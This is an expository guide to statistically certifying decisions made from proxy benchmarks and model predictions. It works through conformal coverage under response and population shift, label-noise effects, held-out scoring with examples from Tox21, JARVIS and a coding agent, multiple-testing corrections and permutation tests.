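If the team wants crystals with a large band gap, even a valid margin for formation energy doesn't help. Mansouri and Arai built an artificial task to measure how far coverage can fall in such a case. Each candidate consists of eight hidden numbers, and every response is a weighted sum of them. The benchmark takes four measurements that contain only three independent pieces of information. The deployment response is another weighted sum, which the benchmark measurements sometimes almost reproduce and sometimes mostly miss. Mansouri and Arai set 95% margins and averaged the results over 50 versions of the task.

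| Labels used to set the margin | Response used to score it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 94.98% |
| Benchmark | Deployment | 10.07% |
| Deployment | Deployment | 94.42% |
| Benchmark, plus an allowance for what it leaves out | Deployment | 94.91% |

Only the response changed between the first two rows. Two common warning signs, how unusual a candidate's inputs are and how much 50 retrained copies of the model disagree, were almost uncorrelated with the loss of coverage, because the candidates' inputs were ordinary and the copies disagreed only about the benchmark response.

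### An allowance for what the benchmark leaves out

The allowance in the last row comes from a short derivation. Let the vector s hold a candidate's hidden numbers and the vector k hold the weights of the deployment response, so that Y = k·s. Split k into two parts, p and r. The part p is a combination of the benchmark's own weights, and r is the remainder, at right angles to all of them. Then

Y = p·s + r·s

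The benchmark results determine p·s, up to an error of at most δ. They carry no information about r·s, because adding any multiple of r to s leaves every benchmark result unchanged. Suppose the prediction ŷ assumes some typical value for the unmeasured part of s, and the candidate's real value differs from it by a vector u. The resulting error in Y is r·u, which cannot exceed the length of r times the length of u. If g is the length of r and R is an upper limit on the length of u, then

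|Y − ŷ| ≤ δ + R·g

The team can estimate δ from benchmark data. It can calculate g if it knows the weights, as Mansouri and Arai did in their artificial task, but nobody has such weights for Tox21. R has to come from outside the benchmark, from someone who knows how much candidates with identical results can differ. Mansouri and Arai suggest basing it on the variation between repeated measurements, known discrepancies between a simulation and reality, validation cases, or a tolerance accepted in the field. The team must declare R before certifying anything.

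Suppose a candidate passes if Y is above 0.4, and its benchmark-based prediction is 0.7. Suppose also that the benchmark is perfectly accurate (δ = 0), R = 1 and g = 0.5. The interval then runs from 0.2 to 1.2, which includes the threshold, so the candidate stays undecided. A candidate would be certain to pass only if its prediction were above 0.9, and certain to fail only if its prediction were at or below −0.1.

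If the team had declared R = 0.5, the interval would have run from 0.45 to 0.95 and the candidate would have passed. No benchmark result could show that this choice was too optimistic. Someone who gains from approvals should therefore not set R, especially once the predictions are available.

Mansouri and Arai also set δ to zero throughout the artificial task and varied g. The rule certified 100% of candidates at g = 0, 69.9% at g = 0.5 and 45.4% at g = 1. When they added a measurement of the missing part, the share stayed at 100%.

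Reliable knowledge of the subject can replace that measurement. In another experiment by Mansouri and Arai, Y = b + 0.9h, where b is a benchmark result between −1 and 1, h is hidden, and the threshold is again 0.4. If the team knows only that h lies between −1.2 and 1.2, the margin is 1.08. No candidate is then certain to pass, and only those with b below −0.68, about 16% of the range, are certain to fail. The rule decided 16.1% of candidates. When Mansouri and Arai supplied a law that fixes h to within 0.12 once b is known, the margin shrank to about 0.11 and the decided share rose to 97.0%. Neither case produced false decisions. The law was true because they had generated the data from it. A false law would give equally narrow intervals in the wrong places.

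Choosing the model with the lowest benchmark error can also pick the wrong one. Mansouri and Arai compared five models that capture between three and eight independent parts of the response. The model with the lowest benchmark error certified only 6% of its top 100 candidates, while one with a higher error certified all of its top 100 because it captured everything the deployment response depends on. In all 50 runs of this kind, the model with the lowest benchmark error was not the best at certifying. When all the models had equal noise, it was not the best in 72% of runs, close to the 80% expected from picking a model at random.

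Mansouri and Arai chose these geometries to produce the effect. The 10.07% coverage shows that a guarantee valid for one response can fail almost completely for another, but it does not show how often this happens in practice. If the benchmark measured nearly everything the deployment response depends on, coverage would stay close to 95%.

### Recalibrating a judge on other subjects

The loss can also occur with real models when the meaning of the label stays the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used language-model judges to estimate the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. Such estimates are often overconfident. A standard remedy, Platt scaling, uses labelled cases to fit a two-parameter curve that converts the raw scores into better probabilities.

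For each domain, Afrin and Shihab fitted the recalibration curve on the other seven domains, then accepted every answer with a probability of at least 0.5 and abstained on the rest, with a decision cost of 0.5 per abstention. Recalibration pushed many scores below the cut-off, which reduced the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision cost from 0.507 to 0.728. Abstaining on every answer would have given an average decision cost of 0.5, lower than the results with or without recalibration.

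They also fitted curves on one domain at a time and scored the probabilities by their average squared distance from the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Platt scaling fitted on another domain made this score worse in 34% of transfers. The paper compares that with 9% for temperature scaling, a simpler one-parameter method, fitted on 16 labels from the new domain, so both the method and the labels differ. When the method is held fixed, the 16 local labels reduced the figure from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling and from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from the simpler method.

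Most of the judges were small open models, and each domain had only 40 questions. Using stronger judges did not make it safer to reuse a calibration fitted on another domain. Reused Platt scaling did harm in 55% of transfers for four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it made Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities worse on average. Calibrating Sonnet 4.5 with 16 labels from the target domain improved its probabilities and never did harm.

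### Wrong labels in the calibration data

In many projects, the calibration labels are themselves proxies. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) states that a conformal set calibrated on noisy labels has a coverage guarantee for those labels, but not for the true ones. Whether this is dangerous depends on the kind of error in the labels.

Random label errors tend to make a guarantee too cautious. Suppose the judge in the *SCOPE* example accepts 100 verdicts, of which 5 are wrong. With correct labels the sum is −5, well below the limit. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, about 14 verdicts look wrong, the sum rises to +4, and the rule must abstain more often. The sum rises because most accepted verdicts are right, so a random flip turns a −0.1 into a +0.9 far more often than the reverse. For numerical predictions, *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label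 Noise* (2025) reports intervals that are too wide and cover the truth more often than promised.

Errors that the label source shares with the judge have the opposite effect. Suppose 16 of the 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, and a second model that supplies the labels makes the same mistake on 8 of them. The calibration data then contain only 8 visible errors, the sum is −2, and the rule certifies an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 16%. The guarantee is a valid limit on disagreement with the second model. The biography filter's guarantee is also relative to its reference labels, so an unsupported claim does not count as an error if those labels mark it as supported.

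*Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (Lu, Chi and Zhang, 2026) works out how much protection wrong labels can remove. Its method could help a hospital that predicts how much each patient would benefit from a treatment and wants to act only where the prediction is accurate to within some tolerance. Nobody can observe the error of such a prediction, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so the method estimates a proxy error from recorded outcomes.

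The proxy error can be far from the true one without doing any damage. If the tolerance is 2, it makes no difference whether an error of 5 appears as 9, since both exceed the tolerance. An error of 2.1 that appears as 1.9 does matter, because it turns an unacceptable prediction into an acceptable one. Let Δ be the expected share of calibration cases whose proxy error falls on the wrong side of the tolerance. If the method promises that at most a fraction α of the selected predictions will be unacceptable on average, and it chooses from m candidates, the limit weakens to

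α + m·Δ

With α = 10%, Δ = 1% and five candidates, the limit is 15%. With 100 candidates it is 110%, which has no effect because a rate cannot exceed 100%. These limits are for the worst case. In simulations with known true errors, the actual rate stayed close to or below the promised rate. But a hospital cannot calculate Δ from its own records, because that would require the true errors.

Even a proxy that is right on average can misclassify many cases. The expected square of the proxy error is the square of the true error plus the variance of the noise. If the true error is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the proxy error is typically about 3.2, so an accurate prediction looks unacceptable. Lu, Chi and Zhang subtract part of the estimated noise, so their method selects many more of the accurate predictions. Subtracting too much would make bad predictions look accurate, so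 they tune the amount on separate validation data.

### Predictions counted as measurements

Some teams add a model's predictions to their data as if they were measurements. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that this can make a procedure certify the worse of two candidates with probability one.

Two candidates are enough for the proof. Candidate A has a true value of 0 and candidate B a true value of 1, but the model predicts 1 for A and 0 for B. In each round, the procedure adds one prediction per candidate to the data and recalculates a confidence interval around each average, which shrinks as the number of entries grows. If the margin after k rounds is 1/√k, then after five rounds A's interval runs from 0.55 to 1.45 and B's from −0.45 to 0.45. The intervals no longer overlap, so the procedure certifies A without any real measurement. The formula treats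 the five entries for each candidate as independent observations, although they are copies of one prediction.

Ma and Zhao also prove that a procedure's certificates keep their stated error probability as long as it computes every interval, elimination and final verdict from real measurements. The procedure can then use a model's predictions in any way to decide which candidates to measure next. The guarantee holds even if someone designs the model to mislead, and the only harm a bad model can do is waste measurements.

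A test of this difference used 1,152 settings of a machine-learning program, all evaluated in advance. A search guided by a good model reached the target quality after 94 real evaluations, compared with 204 for random choice. A search guided by a deliberately biased model did worse than random choice most of the way, but its final recommendation was still based on real evaluations. When the biased model was used without checking, the setting it selected had a predicted score of 0.43 and an actual score of 0.34.

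Those recommendations used up to 340 evaluations and came with no certificate, while certifying a near-best setting took an average of 480,555. The proof does not rule out every use of predictions in a certificate. Ma and Zhao allow for methods that first calibrate the predictions against real measurements. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes one for language-model judges, which estimates the judge's error rates on a small set of human labels and adjusts the test accordingly.

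### When the population changes

A guarantee can also fail when the label is right, if the new cases differ from the calibration cases. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues) gives the example of an image classifier calibrated on daytime photographs and used at night. Statisticians call such a change *covariate shift* if the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same.

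Under covariate shift, a team can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose the software company has records of 900 short repairs by its coding agent, of which 2% failed, and 100 long ones, of which 12% failed. The overall failure rate is 3%. If half of next quarter's repairs will be long, the company should count each long repair five times and each short one about 0.56 times, which gives a failure rate of 7%. However, the 1,000 weighted cases are only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

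Weighting fails if the old cases contain nothing like the new ones. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) note in *KMM-CP* that the weights become unstable when the two populations barely overlap. Afrin and Shihab had this problem with their judges. Weighting worked in an artificial test they designed for it, but in the real transfers a simple classifier could tell one domain's questions from another's almost perfectly, and weighting did not change the results.

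Selecting the candidates that look best also changes the population, even when they come from the same pool. Ma and Zhao set conformal lower limits with an allowed failure rate of 20%. The limits held for random candidates but failed for up to 99% of the candidates the model ranked highest. In *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), ordinary 90% limits covered only 41.6% of the candidates chosen by an optimiser. Weights that accounted for this selection raised coverage to 99.0%, but the method then certified only 16.7% of the candidates.

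*ShiftBench* (Salian, 2026) tests methods meant for a changed population. Each method receives a trained classifier, calibration data and a description of the new population. For every subgroup, it must either certify that a large enough share of the classifier's positive predictions are correct, or abstain. Across 38 real datasets and nine methods, no false certifications occurred in 19,600 trials where the true share was right at the required minimum. This is good evidence of safety, but even a 1% false certification rate would have allowed about 196, so the methods probably also abstain in many cases they could have certified. Salian also warns that the lower bound from weighted conformal prediction may be too optimistic for this purpose, because it applies to one new case, while these certificates concern the average over a subgroup.

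Certifying subgroups separately takes many labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many accepted calibration cases a team needs for an 80% chance of certifying that at least 90% of decisions are correct. If the true error rate is 5%, one group needs 179 cases, and fifty groups certified together need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407, because 9% is harder to distinguish from the 10% limit.

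None of these corrections helps if the relation between the inputs and the label has changed. Afrin and Shihab give a small example. A judge assigns half of the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%, and in the old domain these probabilities are exactly right. They are still right in one new domain but reversed in another, where the answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time and vice versa. In all three domains, the scores have the same distribution and half the answers are correct, so the reversal can't be seen from the scores or the overall accuracy. No method can detect it without labels from the new domain that are matched to individual scores.

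Replacing the label creates the same difficulty, even when the cases stay the same. Reweighting the Tox21 compounds to resemble next year's candidates would give a guarantee about next year's nuclear-receptor results, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover SR-p53. A team can identify its problem by measuring the target on a random sample of the original population. If the guarantee fails there, reweighting won't repair it, because the population hasn't changed. If it holds there but fails on new cases, the cause is either a different mix of cases or a changed relation between inputs and target, and reweighting can correct only the first.

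## Scoring decisions on held-out target labels

The most direct way to measure how often a rule is wrong is to apply it to cases whose target labels nobody has looked at, then check the labels and count the mistakes. A team can do this for any rule, whether it uses a benchmark score, a language-model judge or a conformal interval. The result depends on which cases the team holds out, what it fixes before seeing the labels, and which cases it counts.

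### The procedure

1. The team names the unit that will be new in deployment, such as a patient, a hospital, a month or a prompt. It keeps all records from one unit on the same side of the split.
2. Using only calibration data, it fixes every part of the rule: the inputs, the grouping, the thresholds, the minimum group size and the reasons for leaving a case out.
3. It applies the rule to the held-out cases and records a decision for each one, including "defer".
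4. It opens the target labels and counts the false decisions, both as a share of all held-out cases and as a share of the decided ones.

The unit used to split the data matters because related records share information. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of brain recordings from 30 people, cut into 600 segments. For a claim about new people, the study has 30 independent units. If the researchers split by segment, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by recognizing traits of people it saw in training.

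Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, measured how the choice of test split changes the score of a model that predicts how soon someone will remove a line of code. The score is the share of pairs of lines that the model orders correctly, so chance is 0.5. The model scored 0.83 when Gurov split the lines by file, about 0.75 when he kept lines added in the same commit (one saved change to the code) together, and 0.72 when he trained it on the past and tested it on the following six months. Lines added together tend to survive or be removed together, and a split by file puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

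Only the last design matches the software company's plan for its coding agent, because the company will use its merging rule on future repairs. It should set the rule on repairs from before a cutoff date and score it on later ones. The target label takes 60 days to arrive, so the rule has to stay fixed for at least that long.

The second step covers more than the final threshold. Baygin and colleagues construct a dataset of 60 records with random labels and noise for features. If the analyst picks the features that best match the labels across all 60 records before splitting the data, the model appears to be 93.3% accurate. If the analyst picks the features separately within each training portion, accuracy is 51.7%, about what guessing would give. The same problem arises when someone looks at the held-out mistakes and then adjusts the rule. Those cases have become calibration data, so the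 team needs new held-out cases.

The fourth step needs both counts because a rule can lower its error rate over all cases by deciding fewer of them, and a rule that defers every case has an error rate of 0%. For a patient whose case the rule has decided, the relevant figure is the error rate among decided cases, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls *selective risk*.

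The team should also read the decided cases, because the rule may have decided only the obvious ones. Gurov found that 80% of the forty lines a model rated most likely to need revision were revised, compared with 15% of forty random lines. But 37 of the forty top-rated lines were obvious cases, such as leftover debugging output. When such lines were excluded and the rest were ranked within each project, 49% of the top-ranked 1% were revised within a year, against a base rate of 21%.

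### The locked JARVIS replay

One of Mansouri and Arai's experiments follows this order closely. It uses 187 materials from JARVIS, each with a computed formation energy and two computed band gaps, one from the optB88vdW method and one from the MBJ method. The benchmark evidence is the formation energy. The target label is whether the optB88vdW band gap is above 1 electronvolt, which is true for 33.7% of the materials.

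The rule may use one *additional measurement*, a further response recorded to help settle the decision. The options are the MBJ band gap and a synthetic control, which Mansouri and Arai made by adding random noise to the formation energy. The control correlates with the formation energy at about 0.96, so it mostly repeats the benchmark.

Each of 200 random splits had about 131 calibration materials and 56 held-out materials. For each split, a program used the calibration materials to choose a measurement. It then sorted the materials into eight bands by formation energy and eight by the chosen measurement, which gives up to 64 groups. A group could certify a decision if it contained at least three calibration materials, all with the same target label.

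Before scoring, the program saved its choice and decisions to files and computed a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. Mansouri and Arai's selection method chose the MBJ band gap in every split. Two common alternatives, which favour measurements that are uncertain or that agree with the benchmark, chose the control.

| Additional measurement | Decided share | Wrong, out of all held-out cases | Wrong, out of decided cases |
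|---|---|---|---|
| MBJ band gap | 72.0% | 0.54% | 0.75% |
| Synthetic control | 15.1% | 3.69% | 24% |

Mansouri and Arai report the first two columns, and the last follows by division. With the control, the error rate was a low 3.69%, but the rule decided only eight or nine materials per split and got about two of them wrong.

The replay shows that the selection method passes an easy test. The MBJ band gap correlates with the target at 0.98, and both are computer calculations of the same property, so the program had to choose between a near-copy of the target and a near-copy of the benchmark. Whether the method would find a useful measurement among twenty mediocre ones remains untested here. Mansouri and Arai describe the replay as a validation experiment, not as advice to measure MBJ band gaps.

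The hashes protect only against changes made after the files were written. Because the JARVIS data are public, someone could have tried many group sizes or thresholds on them before settling on these, and the hashes would not reveal it. The protection would be stronger if an outside party withheld the target labels until it received the files.

Baygin and colleagues stress that repeated splits show how much a result depends on the split but add no independent cases, so 200 splits are not equivalent to 200 experiments. If the rule had decided about 135 of the 187 materials (72%) once each and got one wrong, the true error rate among decided cases could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

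### Why the calibration data looked clean

With the synthetic control, about 24% of the rule's certified decisions were wrong. Its error rate on the calibration data was necessarily zero, because the rule certified only groups with no disagreements.

Three labels often agree by chance. If the measurements carried no information about the band gap, three materials would all be above the threshold with probability 0.337³, or 3.8%, and all at or below it with probability 0.663³, or 29.1%. About a third of such groups would therefore look unanimous, and the next material in one of these unanimous groups would contradict the certificate about 37% of the time. The observed rate of 24% is lower, so formation energy carries some information about the band gap, but three agreeing labels could not show how little information it carries.

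Under the usual 95% confidence bound, three unanimous labels rule out only exception rates above 63%. Almost all the evidence that the MBJ decisions are reliable therefore comes from the held-out labels rather than the calibration groups.

### Two replays that measured almost everything

Mansouri and Arai's best-known results come from two larger replays, one on the Tox21 compounds and one on band-gap decisions in JARVIS. Each compares the majority rule, which decides every case, with a policy they call certify-then-acquire, which acts on unanimous groups and measures the target for all other cases.

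| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Simple policy: wrong, out of all cases | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Certify-then-acquire: wrong, out of all cases | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Decided without measuring the target | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Wrong, out of those decided without measuring | about 4% | about 5% |

Nearly all the errors disappear in the first two rows entirely because the policy measured compounds. Certification decided almost none of them, as the third row shows. The policy sent 99.3% of the Tox21 compounds to the SR-p53 assay, and a measured compound can't count as a false decision because the assay result is the target label. Certification didn't change any answers in Tox21, since the label of a unanimous group is also its majority label.

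The rule was wrong on about 4% of the Tox21 compounds it decided. That is more than three times the simple policy's error rate of 1.19% over all compounds, and worse than passing the same number of randomly chosen compounds, which would be wrong about 1.4% of the time.

This comparison warrants caution because it rests on small numbers. Mansouri and Arai report 25.6 fewer false decisions per split, which implies about 2,200 held-out compounds. On that estimate, the rule decided an average of about 15 compounds per split and got 0.6 of them wrong. But a group needs at least 50 calibration compounds to qualify, so it should have about as many in the held-out half. With an average of only 15, the rule probably certified nothing in most splits and a whole group in a minority of them.

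A made-up group of 100 compounds shows how this could produce the errors. All 100 share the same seven results, and two of them activate p53. In about a quarter of random splits, both active compounds land in the held-out half. The calibration half then contains no active compounds, so the rule certifies the group, and two of its 50 held-out decisions (4%) are wrong. Averaged over all splits, that is about 12 decisions and 0.5 errors, close to the published figures. The real groups must differ somewhat, because the worst tenth of splits had about four errors or more. Still, the replay gives no evidence that certified compounds are safer than others.

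In JARVIS, the error rate among the decided materials was about 5%, well below the simple policy's 20.3%, so certification did select easier cases there. Each new material's group consisted of the calibration materials whose predicted energy was within the model's average error of its own. Mansouri and Arai give no minimum group size for this replay, so a material with an unusual predicted energy might qualify based on very few neighbours.

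They also describe one JARVIS split in which the model with the most accurate formation energies made 613 false band-gap decisions, while certify-then-acquire with another model made none. They call this split representative, but according to their methods, they picked case studies by the largest difference between the two models. They also compared a policy that decided every case with one that could measure the target.

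A rule can decide far more compounds if it has better evidence and learns from target labels. Mansouri and Arai trained an ordinary classifier on the calibration compounds' SR-p53 labels, using the seven assay results and a text code for each compound's chemical structure. It decided 92.0% of the held-out compounds with 0.95% false decisions, a real but modest improvement on the 1.4% false decisions from passing every compound.

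### How many target labels a low error rate needs

The 5.8% limit for fifty unanimous labels holds only if the team tests a single group. With many groups, one of them may well look clean by chance. To keep the total risk of a false certificate at 5%, a team can divide the 5% equally among its m groups. The bound for n unanimous labels is then

1 − (0.05/m)^(1/n)

| Unanimous labels in each group | Highest exception rate still possible, one group tested | The same with 20 groups tested |
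|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 11% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 597 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Mansouri and Arai give this correction in their methods but used the simpler unanimity rule in their replays. This explains the Tox21 result, because the replay required 50 unanimous labels, while a team would need 213 to show that even one group has an active rate below the overall 1.4%.

Requiring every sampled decision to be correct is also harsh, because a good rule will sometimes be wrong. The software company wants to show that at most 5% of the repairs it merges will fail. It could decide in advance to allow a few failures in a larger sample. The table gives the smallest sample that supports the claim at 95% confidence, and the chance that an agent with a true failure rate of 2% would pass.

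| Failures tolerated | Merged repairs needed | Chance that the 2% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

With 59 repairs, the company would reject an adequate agent more than half the time. It has to choose the row before it sees any labels, because extending the sample from 59 to 93 after finding one failure would give a bad agent a second chance to pass.

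Only decided cases count towards these samples. If the agent's changes pass the automated tests 60% of the time, the company needs about 300 pull requests to get 181 merged repairs. *Learn then Test* (2021), which describes a general method for choosing thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, also calculates its exact binomial bound from decided cases alone. In its image-classification experiment, it drops any threshold that fewer than 25 cases pass.

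The labels must also come from independent units. In Gurov's study, accounting for correlated outcomes among lines in the same project made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide. Cutting a sample to a hundredth of its size would make the interval roughly ten times as wide. If the agent repairs the same fault in forty files, the company should probably count that as one repair.

### Searching over many proxies

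Teams usually test several proxies, such as different judges, datasets or prompts, and keep the one that looks best. Each attempt is another chance that a bad candidate scores well by luck. Mahato and Dhungana (2026) propose a procedure for this problem in *ProxyGuard*. In their main case, a group can't share its real data, so it releases a substitute, such as synthetic records, on which others build a model. The question is whether that model will work well enough on the real population.

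The team first writes down its requirements, each with a numerical limit, such as a maximum average loss from wrong decisions. It finishes all training and threshold-setting before anyone looks at the held-out target cases. Each candidate must then pass a statistical test on every requirement, so a good result on one can't make up for a doubtful result on another.

In each of 5,000 trials, Mahato and Dhungana simulated 20 candidates, all invalid, and picked the one with the strongest apparent evidence.

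| How the team tests | Trials in which an invalid candidate passed |
|---|---|
| Tests the chosen candidate on the target cases used to choose it | 43.5% |
| Tests the chosen candidate once on new, sealed target cases | 3.1% |
| Tests all 20 on the original cases, with Holm's correction | 2.4% |

In a related simulation, a team that accepted any candidate whose observed averages were within the limits, without running a test, approved an invalid candidate every time.

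Holm's correction makes the test stricter when there are more candidates. Suppose the software company compares 20 agents on the same held-out repairs and wants at most a 5% chance of approving any agent that fails too often. The agent with the strongest evidence must pass at a level of 5%/20, or 0.25%. If it does, the next must pass at 5%/19, and so on until an agent does not pass. The first agent therefore needs 117 repairs without a failure, instead of 59.

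Alternatively, the company can choose one agent on older data and test only that one on 59 sealed repairs. This requires fewer target labels, but the company can approve only that agent. With Holm's correction, it can approve several agents, and the correction remains valid even though all the tests use the same repairs.

ProxyGuard gives one of three verdicts. *Validated* means the data show that every requirement is within its limit. *Violation detected* means a separate test shows that at least one is over its limit. Everything else is *unresolved*. Without the third verdict, a team with too little data would have to call an untested candidate either good or bad. In trials on real data about online shoppers, the procedure left two versions of a synthetic-data generator unresolved and detected a violation only in a third, deliberately degraded version.

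Requirements about small groups often remain unresolved. In one simulation, the group made up 2% of the population, so a random sample of 1,000 cases contained about 20 members, and the procedure validated none of the adequate candidates. With 500 members in the sample, it validated every adequate candidate, but finding that many could require screening about 25,000 people.

Validating one dataset also provides little evidence about the next one from the same generator. Mahato and Dhungana calculate that a team would need at least 17 releases, all validated, to conclude that a generator produces an adequate dataset more than 80% of the time. The company would face the same problem if it retrained its agent every month. A good result for the January version would be evidence about that version, but the company would need to test many versions to support a claim about the training process.

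Mahato and Dhungana restrict the certificate to the requirements, limits and target population that the team registered. It doesn't cover unlisted subgroups or a generator retuned after the audit. Many of their tests used target samples with equal numbers from each class, so those results apply to an equal mixture, not to the classes' natural frequencies.

### Does reusing a test set do much harm in practice?

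A simulation in which every candidate was invalid produced a 43.5% rate of false validation. Experience with public benchmarks is more reassuring. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. Entrants could adjust their models after seeing their scores on a public leaderboard, while the final ranking used separate data. The analysis found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One explanation, given in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained for the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, which leaves less room to exploit the quirks of a particular test set.

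This evidence is mostly about scores and rankings, but a small shift in score may move a candidate across a pass mark without changing the ranking. A deliberate search can also do more damage than ordinary competition. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes attacks on four language-model benchmarks that undermined the selection of the best model, even though the attacker saw only limited leaderboard feedback, such as new record scores. Selection failed because a model could come first on the test set without coming first on held-out data.

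AI agents that improve themselves against a benchmark are routinely tested many times. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling the agent only whether each change passed, and dividing the permitted error among all possible sequences of answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 sequences. If the software company divided its 5% permitted error equally among them, an agent would need 194 repairs without a failure instead of 59. For a stream of candidates, Mahato and Dhungana give the option of testing each one on new target cases with a smaller error allowance than the one before, about 3% for the first candidate and 0.03% for the tenth.

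### An audit in which no reversal survived

Held-out scoring can also correct the opposite mistake of announcing, on thin evidence, that a benchmark picks the wrong winner. Kim (2026), in *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, compared the best forecasting model on a leaderboard with the model that did best after a fixed rule turned its forecasts into actions, such as sending alerts. Changing the set of alerts could incur a penalty. In 155 of 362 combinations of data, rule and penalty level, the two measures had different winners.

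Kim set a series of checks in advance and stopped testing each case at the first check it failed. None of the 155 cases passed every check.

| Why the case failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The winners already differed when changing alerts cost nothing | 96 |
| The two models were nearly tied | 2 |
| The loss from choosing the leaderboard winner could have been chance | 32 |
| The reversal did not recur often enough | 25 |

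The last three rows show 59 cases in which someone could have published a reversal that the data did not firmly support. Mansouri and Arai report that choosing models by certification instead of formation-energy accuracy changed the choice in all 50 JARVIS splits. The same checks would be worth running there, because the choice can change in every split even when the two models are almost equally good.

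Kim wanted to isolate reversals caused by the cost of changing alerts. The 96 cases in the first row show a disagreement without any such cost, so something else must have caused it. These cases still matter to someone deciding whether to deploy the leaderboard winner, because the score may be rewarding something other than the value of the decisions, which a deployment evaluation should detect. Kim labels them as warnings, not as evidence of safety.

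The checks can confirm a reversal when the data are good enough. In a separate test on hourly traffic data, the same model won on both measures when there was no penalty for changing alerts. At the middle penalty level, a model with smoother forecasts achieved higher utility than the leaderboard winner in all 100 runs, by an average of 7.0 units (95% interval 6.8 to 7.3). The winner reacted quickly to every change in traffic, which made its forecasts more accurate but its alerts more erratic.

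Kim then reran the checks on smaller samples of those runs. Even this clear reversal never passed with 20 runs or fewer, but it always passed with 30. A case with too few runs would therefore fail even if its reversal was real. The audit shows that 155 mismatches are weak evidence of 155 bad choices, but it can't show that the leaderboard winners were the right ones to deploy.

### What a random split cannot show about a new setting

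Mansouri and Arai draw the calibration and held-out cases in each replay from the same finite dataset, and they state that the results are not guarantees for a wider population. A random half of the Tox21 compounds resembles the other half, but future compounds may come from chemical families that the screen never included.

*Refnd* (2026) shows the size of this effect for two models that predict how well peptides, short chains of amino acids, kill microbes. With a random split, the models' predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.60 and 0.66. With a split that kept similar peptides on the same side, both correlations fell to about 0.51. The random split also exaggerated the second model's advantage, which came largely from peptides that closely resembled ones in the training data.

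A random split is sometimes the right choice. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 benchmark datasets, concludes that random splits are adequate for typical benchmark data without a time structure. In one dataset on advertising clicks, keeping each advertisement's records on one side of the split changed the AUC by only 0.01, though the paper predicts larger effects with patients or customers. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of small drones, notes that random splits can suit a model that only has to fill gaps within a known period. A hospital that will use a rule on patients similar to its past ones can reasonably split its data by patient at random.

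If the rule will be used at a new hospital, the team has to hold out whole hospitals, because splitting each hospital's patients between the training and test data leaves no new hospital to test. Each hospital then counts as one case. Suppose a team has data from five hospitals, holds out each in turn, and finds that the rule works every time. If those five are a random sample of hospitals, the rule could still fail in up to 45% of others, at 95% confidence. Testing thousands of patients per hospital would make each result more precise but would not lower that figure.

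Time periods are just as scarce. When Gurov repeated the forward test from five starting dates, the score for predicting removals ranged from 0.55, barely better than chance, to 0.72, depending on which projects were removing code. A good score in one quarter would therefore be weak evidence about the next. If the software company buys another firm, it will have no held-out repairs from that firm's code, and an engineer should keep reviewing the agent's changes there until it has some.

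## Permutation controls: what shuffling the labels can and cannot show

A rule can score well by luck, even on properly held-out cases. A *permutation control* estimates the score luck alone would produce by shuffling the target labels among the cases, which breaks their link to the evidence, and running the analysis again. If the shuffled labels give about the same score as the real ones, the score is no evidence that the benchmark carries information about the target.

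### How the test works

1. The team computes a statistic with the real labels, such as an AUC or a decided share.
2. It shuffles the labels at random among the cases.
3. It reruns every step that used the labels and computes the statistic again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. It counts the shuffles whose statistic was at least as large as the real one, and calculates

p = (1 + count) / (1 + B)

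The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the labels had no connection with the evidence. Suppose a toxicity score ranks eight compounds, and the four active ones rank highest. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight compounds "active", and only one labels the top four, so p is 1/70, or 1.4%. With thousands of compounds, there are too many arrangements to list, so the team draws a random sample of B shuffles.

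The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the real arrangement is one of the possible ones. If the labels have no connection with the evidence, the real statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, which is also the argument behind conformal prediction. So p can never be below 1/(1 + B). With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or 0.0099, however strong the link. A team that tests 20 proxies with Holm's correction needs a p of 0.0025 or less for its best one, so no proxy could pass with 100 shuffles, and the team needs at least 399.

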